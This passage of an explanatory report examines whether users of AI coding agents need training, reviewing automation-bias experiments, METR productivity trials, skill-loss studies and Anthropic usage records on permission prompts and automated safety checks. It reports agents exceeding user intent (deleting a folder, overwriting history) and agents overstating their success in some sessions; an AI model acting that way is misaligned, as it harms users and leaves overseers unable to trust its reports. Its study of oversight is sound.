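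Telling people that a system can fail is cheaper than staging failures during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, compared the two approaches with another 24 participants. During training, one group experienced faults that the aid missed, while the other was only told that failures might occur. The first group later overlooked fewer of the faults that the aid missed. But they were just as likely as the other group to follow a wrong diagnosis, because they had learned to distrust only the aid's alarms.

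AI agents can fail in many ways, which makes it hard to design a course on them. An office worker who has practised finding wrong invoice totals may be no better at noticing that an agent has deleted a folder.

Dissanayake and colleagues came close to testing the same method on a coding agent. Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had actually performed, and then did three more. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better targeted, and they recognised 54% of the defects, up from 31%. Because everyone received the feedback, some of the gain could have come from practice. One participant said the results had made him suspect a trap in the questions. That suspicion would soon fade in a job where the agent is nearly always right.

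The benefit may fade after a single correct task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, a single training session when the product arrives would do little to help reviewers a month later.

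In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey had co-written the papers on both 2008 experiments in which training helped, so the quotation probably means that training can't eliminate the bias, not that it has no effect.

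### Courses about the limits of AI

Most employers who train staff to use AI explain how the system works and warn that it makes mistakes, without staging any failures. This kind of training is cheaper, but trials of it with language models have given mixed results.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school-leavers to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text on how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Those who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19.1%, a statistically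 significant difference. Overall, they made the right choice 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% in the other group.

A text that takes four minutes to read is a weak form of training, and it seems to have made students more suspicious without making them more discerning. Peters and Scharlau found something similar when people sorted geometric shapes with increasingly bad advice from an AI system. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study. However, Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with simulated AI systems in which a short text reduced over-reliance.

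More specific instruction can change how people use a chatbot without improving their decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 adults with little chatbot experience to rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All watched a video about AI and its tendency to agree with users. Then 28 learned general prompting techniques, and 32 learned techniques for avoiding agreement, such as leaving their own opinions out of a request. The odds that the AI would repeat a user's mistake in the same position on the list were about a quarter as high in the second group as in the first. But the AI carried over just as many of the users' mistakes overall, and the users' final rankings were no more accurate.

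The most encouraging trial gave participants more time and let them practise. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a two-hour workshop in a French school, where pupils aged about 13 to 15 judged chatbot answers together and repaired poor prompts. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 others used a chatbot to work on six science problems that the workshop had not covered. When pupils used a suggested prompt that left out important information, those who had attended asked follow-up questions 59.2% of the time and the others 27.9%, a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations. Those who had attended also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their final scores were modestly higher. Because the school's timetable decided which classes attended, the groups may already have differed. The analysis also leaves out 27 pupils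 who took the workshop but missed the test.

Bad AI advice can still mislead professionals who have had much longer training. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult accurate suggestions from GPT-4o, while the other half could consult suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, so the errors may have had a larger effect on those who did.

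Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. The doctors who received flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of all cases, against 90.5% for the others. If they did as well as the others on the three cases with accurate advice, they diagnosed about 62% of the cases with flawed advice correctly. An untrained group might have scored 40% on those cases, or the same 62%.

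These experiments partly support the last link. People catch more errors when they know the subject, or when they have practised on real failures and received feedback. Reading a warning helps little. Telling customers that they need little training is therefore harmful in some settings, but giving them more introductory reading may not make them any safer.

None of the training trials taught people to supervise an agent that acts on their files and then counted the harmful actions people failed to stop. The trials measured how people respond to a chatbot's advice or an industrial alarm. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks, and the training trials fit that description.

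### Safeguards in place of training

If even skilled people review badly, vendors might protect users better by building safeguards than by recommending courses. If training doubled the detection rate, roughly the improvement between the two rounds in the coding experiment, Anthropic's testers would have caught 27% of the dangerous commands, less than a third of what the automated check caught. Fatigue doesn't affect the check after 50 prompts, and employers don't have to pay for the hours. The claim that users need no training could become true for the dangers that such a check covers.

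A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics. One possible reason, according to the article, is that people tend to override good automated advice. Training that makes reviewers more suspicious, as the text did for the Estonian students, could lead them to do this more often.

This argument is strong for obviously dangerous commands, which are what Anthropic tested. Agents also do harm through actions that would be fine if the user had wanted them. Anthropic tried an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee intended, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified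 the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The purchasing worker's request to clear out duplicates was just as vague, and a check could easily have treated it as permission to delete the folder. With a safeguard like this, the worker needs less skill at reviewing actions and more at giving precise instructions.

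Anthropic also chose a low standard for comparison. It wanted to know whether Auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", rather than a trained, attentive reviewer. In its earlier account, the company conceded that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, after it had the results from the 1,053 testers, Anthropic still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that a business runs on).

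Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes seems to conflict with a study in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. The two are compatible if the reviewer is an expert who examines one decision more closely than anyone examines a fifty-first prompt. But then the safeguard has removed the easy part of supervision and left the part that takes the most skill. Ordinary users also have to recognise which changes are high-stakes before they can follow the advice, which appears in the last paragraph of a 16-minute article. MCAS was also automation meant to spare pilots training, and they were unprepared when it failed.

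Mitchell and colleagues' deeper objection is that supervising agents erodes the skills it requires, or "oversight degrades the overseer". They fear the damage could compound, because the design of current agents encourages quick approval. If vendors treat those approvals as a sign of good work and train new models on them, the models may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, making scrutiny harder while people become less capable of it.

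They partly accept the argument that better tools will solve this, and several of their own proposals are tools. An agent could ask users to record their own view before they see its recommendation, or ask them at a critical moment what evidence would change their mind. But they argue that no interface can make up for a user who can't judge the work. So they want employers to have people regularly do the job without AI, and to teach them which errors to expect and how to notice when their attention is flagging.

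The position paper does not test whether any of these remedies works. Its claim about lost skill has some outside support, as Medical Economics notes that researchers have documented a decline in proficiency among endoscopists who worked with AI during colonoscopies. In the coding experiment, error detection rose with skill in Python and was unrelated to experience with agents. If delegating work to agents erodes programming skill, people will catch fewer errors the longer they use agents, and their growing familiarity with the product won't compensate.

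This doesn't mean vendors should bring back permission prompts. Approving dozens of routine commands gives people almost no practice in judgement, because they don't find out when they were wrong, and Anthropic's testers did worse as they saw more prompts. People would therefore lose little skill if an automated check replaced the prompts. It would also remove the careless approvals that Mitchell and colleagues fear vendors will train on. Delegating does deprive people of practice in the work itself, but permission prompts can't restore that.

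Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that employers could plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its swapped prompt. This would help to settle whether training works. They warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer might use the results to judge people's performance. Used with care, it would let a firm test its own staff on their own work. A firm with 300 users could train half of them first and plant one error for each person. If training doubled detection from 14% to 28%, a test of that size would have about an 85% chance of detecting the difference. A vendor with thousands of customers could run the same test and publish the result, which would give buyers a statement of how much training users need that they could check.

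## Experiments on learning to use coding assistants

Planting errors would show whether a course had worked, but it wouldn't measure how long people take to become competent just by using a product. If people learn quickly on the job and can tell when they aren't yet competent, a deployer could reasonably skip the course. Researchers have tested parts of this idea on programmers who use coding assistants, which are AI systems that write or change software.

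### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, run by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, on a project they had worked on for five years on average. METR then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

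Developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take matched the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. But they thought AI made them faster when it made them slower. One likely reason is that developers don't do the same task twice, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. Work may also feel quicker when it is easier. One developer said that using AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, so they probably valued it for something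 besides speed.

These figures describe early 2025 tools on work that suited them badly. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. AI slowed developers most on the kinds of task they knew best. It seemed more useful on unfamiliar tasks, and one developer who was new to a technique estimated that AI had saved three hours. This makes supervision difficult, because people get the most help on tasks where they are least able to tell whether the AI is right.

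### The dispute over experience

One objection is that the developers had not yet learned to use the tool. Nearly all of them had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them basic live training, made sure they could prompt Cursor, accept its changes and undo them, and offered feedback during the trial.

Becker and colleagues looked for signs of learning and found little. AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as it slowed newcomers. Excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI hardly changed the result, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. Only one developer appeared to have more experience than that, and they were roughly 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used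 Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. With both developers included, the estimated effect of AI on the speed of people with more than 50 hours of experience is about zero.

One reading is that skilled use takes much more than 50 hours to learn, so a trial made up mostly of beginners is weak evidence of what a practised user can do. This reading defends the product but contradicts any claim that it is drop-in. If AI made tasks take 19% longer throughout those 50 hours, a developer would finish only about 42 hours' worth of work. The other eight hours would cost $480 at the $60 hourly rate from the earlier purchase example. A buyer told that the product needs no training would not expect that cost.

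The other reading is that practice made little difference because the problem came from the tool and the work. Developers said the AI did not know their projects' unwritten rules, such as why a strange-looking line of code had to stay to support older data. If this reading is right, a course on using Cursor would not have helped much, and developers needed a better product.

The trial cannot settle whether practice makes developers faster with AI. Developers did an average of 8.5 tasks each with AI, at about two hours a task, so they gained only about 17 hours of practice during the trial. Leaving out the first eight tasks removes almost all of a typical developer's work with AI. Only two developers had more than 50 hours of experience, and one was faster with AI while the other was slower. Even a clear advantage for heavy users would be hard to interpret, because their ability to work without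 AI may have faded, which would make the AI look more helpful.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The trial did not produce a reliable figure, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

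METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who did unrelated work while an agent was running found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

In the raw data, the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR treats these numbers as very weak evidence of how much the tools help. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It also thinks the true gain was larger than it measured, because the people and tasks missing from the study were the ones AI would have helped most.

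The returning developers' larger gain may not be due to learning, even though they had probably practised for longer. The two groups' ranges overlap heavily, the new recruits worked on different kinds of project, and the developers who came back may have differed from those who didn't. The returning developers' tools had also improved since the first trial.

METR has since tried methods that do not require anyone to give up AI. In February, METR (2026) published an estimate based on 5,305 records of seven technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. An AI model judged how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task unaided, and by this measure the agent cut the time the staff needed by a factor of between 1.5 and 13. The researcher regards these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the real gain in productivity was substantially lower. In a survey of 349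 technical workers, METR (2026) asked mainly how much more value they created with AI, because people take on different tasks when they have AI. For example, someone might use AI to build a data display in an hour that would have taken days by hand, but they would never have built it without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports the most recent result, from a pilot experiment of 30 November. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and spent eight hours of active work trying to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had AI, the pilot does not show how much either model helps compared with none. It does suggest that a better model can make people much faster without any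 change in their training, which supports the view that vendors can reduce the need for user training by improving the product.

### What happens to the skill of checking code

For safety, a programmer's ability to find errors in the AI's code matters more than speed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this ability in 52 participants, mostly junior engineers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code). Participants wrote two features with Trio, some with an AI assistant that could supply correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

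The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. According to Anthropic, which presents the study as its own research, people who coded by hand made more mistakes and probably learned to find errors by fixing them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

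The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
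| Left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on the AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as those without AI, and took just two and a half minutes longer than those who left everything to the assistant. If this method caused their better scores, a deployer could teach it cheaply. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own methods, so those who scored better may have been keener to learn or may have already known more.

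Anthropic sells a coding agent, yet it warned employers that junior staff who rely on AI may not develop the skills to check the AI's work. This is evidence that vendors sometimes disclose inconvenient findings about training.

### Understanding code that an AI wrote

People also remember less of a program when an AI helped to write it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who did not. The AI group needed 5.9 minutes for one task, and the other group needed 11.4. Straight after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. Two days later, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering a line is not the same as understanding a program, but someone who remembers none of the code has to work out almost all of it again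 when it fails.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested understanding more directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned some students a coding agent that edited their files. The rest got a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as what a given part was for and what would happen if it changed. Finally, they added new features to their game with only the chatbot to help.

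Students with the agent produced better games in less time but understood them much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They were slightly better at adding features because they started from better code. After controlling for the quality of the first version, students who had written their own code did better at extending it. An agent can therefore leave novices with a good program that they are poorly equipped to maintain.

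With the agent, students who knew little about web programming handed in code as accurate as that of more knowledgeable students, but they understood it less. The more knowledgeable students wrote better code when neither group had the agent. A manager who looks only at finished work would therefore find it harder to see who needs training once everyone has an agent.

Students who approved the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who sent their next request without reviewing the last change. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming to begin with, but they still scored below the average of the students who had written their own code.

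In another experiment, the loss was smaller. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, and in a third that was new to the participants, and asked them to find the errors without help.

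| Program | Planted errors found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

AI saved the participants about ten minutes of programming, but it made the search half a minute longer and led them to miss some errors. Many employers would accept that for small programs. Participants expected the gap to grow with larger programs, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also used Qwen3-32B, a modest model that the researchers ran on their own equipment, and participants worked with it through a chat window instead of an agent.

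Participants who rated themselves as better programmers found errors faster, by about 37% for each step on a five-point scale. But in an unplanned analysis, participants with more AI experience took longer to find errors in the code they had written with AI, by roughly 35% per step. The size of that effect is uncertain because the study had so few participants, but Dissanayake and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from experience with agents.

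None of these experiments tested whether the finished code was secure, and most lasted no more than an afternoon. Company records cover a longer period but offer less control. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both made programmers more productive, but after firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, which showed that review time and bugs per developer both grew several times faster than individual output.

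Since these firms chose when to adopt AI, other changes may explain part of the pattern. Still, the records suggest how a developer could be right about working faster while the company gains less, because a colleague has to do the extra checking. An employer that trains only the people who prompt the agent may be overlooking the reviewers, who need the training more.

### Confidence, speed and safe supervision

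People sometimes notice when using a coding assistant has left them with a poorer understanding of their code. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants rated how well they understood each program before learning that they would have to search it for errors. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per error found, so the ratings were somewhat informative. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings scored both programs the same. Balepur and colleagues found that students with the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred to use the agent.

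Knowing about the problem did not make people check more carefully. Recordings showed no obvious difference between how participants tested code they had written with AI and code they had written by hand. Ten admitted checking the AI's code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for their future self.

People seem to judge their understanding somewhat better than their speed, but neither judgement reliably shows who needs training. The developers in METR's study used AI for weeks on work they knew well, and they were wrong even about whether it had made them faster or slower.

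Speed alone doesn't show whether users need training, because a slow user may be supervising the assistant well. In METR's first trial, 75% of developers said that they read every line the AI wrote, and recordings show that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes of a 119-minute task. Some of the slowdown may therefore have come from careful checking. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the fastest participants left everything to the assistant and then scored 39% on the quiz. A vendor that measures how soon new users become productive could conclude in good faith that they need no training, even if they can't supervise the product.

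None of the trials compared trained users with untrained ones, so they do not show how many hours of training people need, but they do suggest what the training should contain. An employer could explain in an hour why it helps to ask the assistant for explanations and to review changes one file at a time. People would then have to keep choosing this slower method, but 25 of the 27 students with an agent pasted the task's instructions into it at least once. People would also need regular practice at writing code themselves, which may be the hardest to arrange, since many of METR's developers would not give up AI for half their tasks even for $50 an hour.

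## Usage records from coding agents

Records of ordinary use don't require anyone to give up AI, so they avoid the problem that hampered METR's second trial. They also cover far more people than any experiment, and METR lists them among the sources it plans to keep studying. But vendors hold most of the records and choose which results to publish. The records mainly contain exchanges between users and agents, so researchers have to infer which users were skilled and whether the work turned out well.

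### Grading expertise from transcripts

The largest study of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model used the transcripts to rate each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The ratings were based on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them.

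The rating reflects a person's expertise in the task, regardless of their job. A senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice when the script mishandles the month-end close. By this standard, the purchasing worker from the opening example could be an expert on invoices and still know nothing about the legal team's folder.

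Anthropic also used the model to assess whether users achieved their goals. A "verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic then compared sessions from the same month that involved work of the same kind and similar value, on the same subject, by people in the same broad type of occupation.

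| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Experts reached verified success in 15% of troubled sessions, compared with 4% for novices. A session counted as troubled if it involved errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Anthropic counted users as giving up if the session failed and produced no code.

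Part of the gap in verified success may come from the method, because the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. Novices still trail by about 14 percentage points on the looser measure, which doesn't require such evidence.

A session can succeed without being safely supervised. If the purchasing worker had thanked the agent for the finished spreadsheet, the session could have counted as a verified success despite the deleted folder. Giving up can be the safest response when a user can't tell what has gone wrong.

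### People who are not programmers

The same study also partly supports the vendors' case. People in software occupations reached verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else. In sessions that changed code, all ten of the largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because they are used to delegating, or because they more often confirm that they got what they wanted.

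Intermediate users also got most of the benefit of expertise. So a vendor is mostly right to tell an accounts department that its staff can get results without learning to program, provided the staff understand accounts.

Finding errors may take more expertise than finishing a task. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed considerably more hidden defects than intermediate programmers did, while success rates in Anthropic's records rise only modestly after the intermediate level. People can finish a task without noticing a defect in the result, and transcripts seldom reveal defects that both the user and the agent missed.

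*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent collection of coding sessions, gives some idea of what they miss. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers agreed to share their logs. The researchers ran an automated security scanner on the code before and after each change. Changes introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99% of the lines, 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing, and 0.12 when people wrote everything.

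The scanner can raise false alarms, and people may let agents write everything on projects where security matters less. Still, someone who can't program has to leave nearly all the code to the agent, and is also the least likely to spot a vulnerability in it.

Active users still had the problem. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, at about the same rate regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote. They evidently cared about the result, but people can insist on visible changes and still overlook a security flaw. The agent also sometimes misleads them. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found agents overstating their success in 1.8% of the sessions.

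### More freedom and more interruptions

Unlike the expertise study, which measures how well people know their task, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long they have used Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without its usual approval prompts about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one request from the user and the work Claude does in response.)

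Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, people learn to supervise by using the agent, and a deployer has less need to teach them.

The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Suppose Claude makes a serious error in 5 of every 100 turns for beginners and in 15 of every 100 for experienced users, whose tasks are harder. Even if every interruption stopped an error, beginners would stop all 5 and experienced users only 9 of 15. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* offers the less flattering interpretation that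 experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Many interruptions have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in about 32% of cases. In another 17%, they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% because they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

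By contrast, Anthropic's own staff intervened less over time. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats more interruptions by customers as a sign of active monitoring, and fewer by its own staff as a sign that Claude needed less help. Both interpretations may be correct, so the number of interruptions is a poor measure of supervision quality unless someone also counts the errors that users let through.

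The experienced users were also unusual. The study tracked people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who left after a bad experience could not reach that number. Some of the difference between beginners and experienced users may therefore come from who stayed rather than from learning.

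In records from software that Anthropic's customers build on its models, human involvement appeared to decline as tasks got harder, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. These figures are probably overestimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they didn't. But only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so most mistakes might be repairable if someone noticed them.

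Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The poor results of the 1,053 testers support that advice, but they don't show that occasional monitoring works better.

### Approving commands but rejecting plans

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This does not prove that they are careless, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all prompts.

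Users' other choices are stronger evidence that they consider most approval prompts a nuisance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had created a standing permission for some commands, and nearly all of them had made one broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point switched approvals off or told Claude to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off.

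The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. Similarly, in the sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues, the step in which an agent finishes planning and prepares to act made up only 0.1% of recorded actions but came immediately before 14.7% of interruptions.

People therefore do exercise judgement when they can evaluate what an agent shows them. A plan is usually written in ordinary language and arrives before the agent has changed anything, whereas a permission prompt may show a technical command in the middle of a long run. Vendors could get better supervision from the same untrained users by asking fewer questions about commands and more about plans.

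Employers could also teach staff to ask for a plan. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that experienced programmers using Cursor were more likely than others to ask its agent to plan or explain, according to LeadDev. But rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach, and a plan agreed at the start won't include a deletion the agent decides on at step 61. If the purchasing agent's plan had included "remove duplicate folders", the worker could at least have asked which folders.

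### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode's automated check in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

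Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Such harm was more common in manual sessions at every severity level tested. This is consistent with the experiment with testers and extends its result to people whose real projects were at stake.

However, the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. In the following invented example, the two modes are equally dangerous, and the systems flag every harmful session.

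| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged for review | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The safety systems could flag more harmless sessions in auto mode because Claude runs for longer there and issues more commands that look suspicious. They could also flag fewer, in which case the real advantage of auto mode would be even larger. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged, or what share of all sessions these represent, so the 6.3% figure does not measure the chance that an ordinary session will cause serious harm.

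Users also chose whether to use auto mode in May and June, and those working on critical systems may have kept manual approval because they wanted more control. If so, their sessions had more potential for serious damage regardless of who approved the commands. Anthropic could separate the effect of the mode from the effect of the work by randomly assigning similar sessions to each mode and counting harm in all of them.

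### What happens to the software

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to study how projects change in the months after their developers adopt Cursor, an AI coding tool. It identified 806 such projects by their Cursor configuration files and compared how each changed after adoption with how similar projects changed over the same period. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between projects and of trends that affect all of them.

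In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. The gain disappeared after two months. But warnings from an automated code checker stayed about 30% higher, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand stayed about 42% higher.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies the same method to 518 projects that had adopted more autonomous coding agents. It separates projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from those that had already used an AI code editor.

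| Average change after adoption | Cursor (He and colleagues) | Agent as first AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agent after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes saved | +3% | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% |
| Code-checker warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Chance could explain both 3% increases, the 6% fall and the 19% rise in warnings, but not the increases in complexity. Teams with earlier AI experience did no better than newcomers at keeping their code simple, although they should have if using AI taught teams to supervise it well. The comparison is imperfect because the experienced projects were larger and more popular, and there were signs that some adopters differed from the comparison projects before they began using agents.

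More complex code also makes supervision harder, because reviewing it takes more skill or more time. He et al. attribute much of the increase in warnings to projects having more code, but complexity rose by about 9% even after they accounted for project size and pace of work.

Company records are more reassuring. Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor's agent with eight that did not. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, organisations with access merged 39% more code changes into their projects each week after the agent became the default, and they did not undo changes significantly more or less often over the next six months. Companies often have reviewers and compulsory tests, whereas half of the projects that adopted Cursor in the GitHub study had three contributors or fewer. A company that already has good checks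 may be able to adopt an agent without much extra preparation. But teams usually undo a change because it causes an obvious problem, and complexity or a security flaw may go unnoticed for longer than six months.

In the same data, programmers with about six and a half more years of work experience were 6% more likely to accept the agent's code. The more experienced programmers may have given better instructions, recognised good code more readily, or checked less. The acceptance rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

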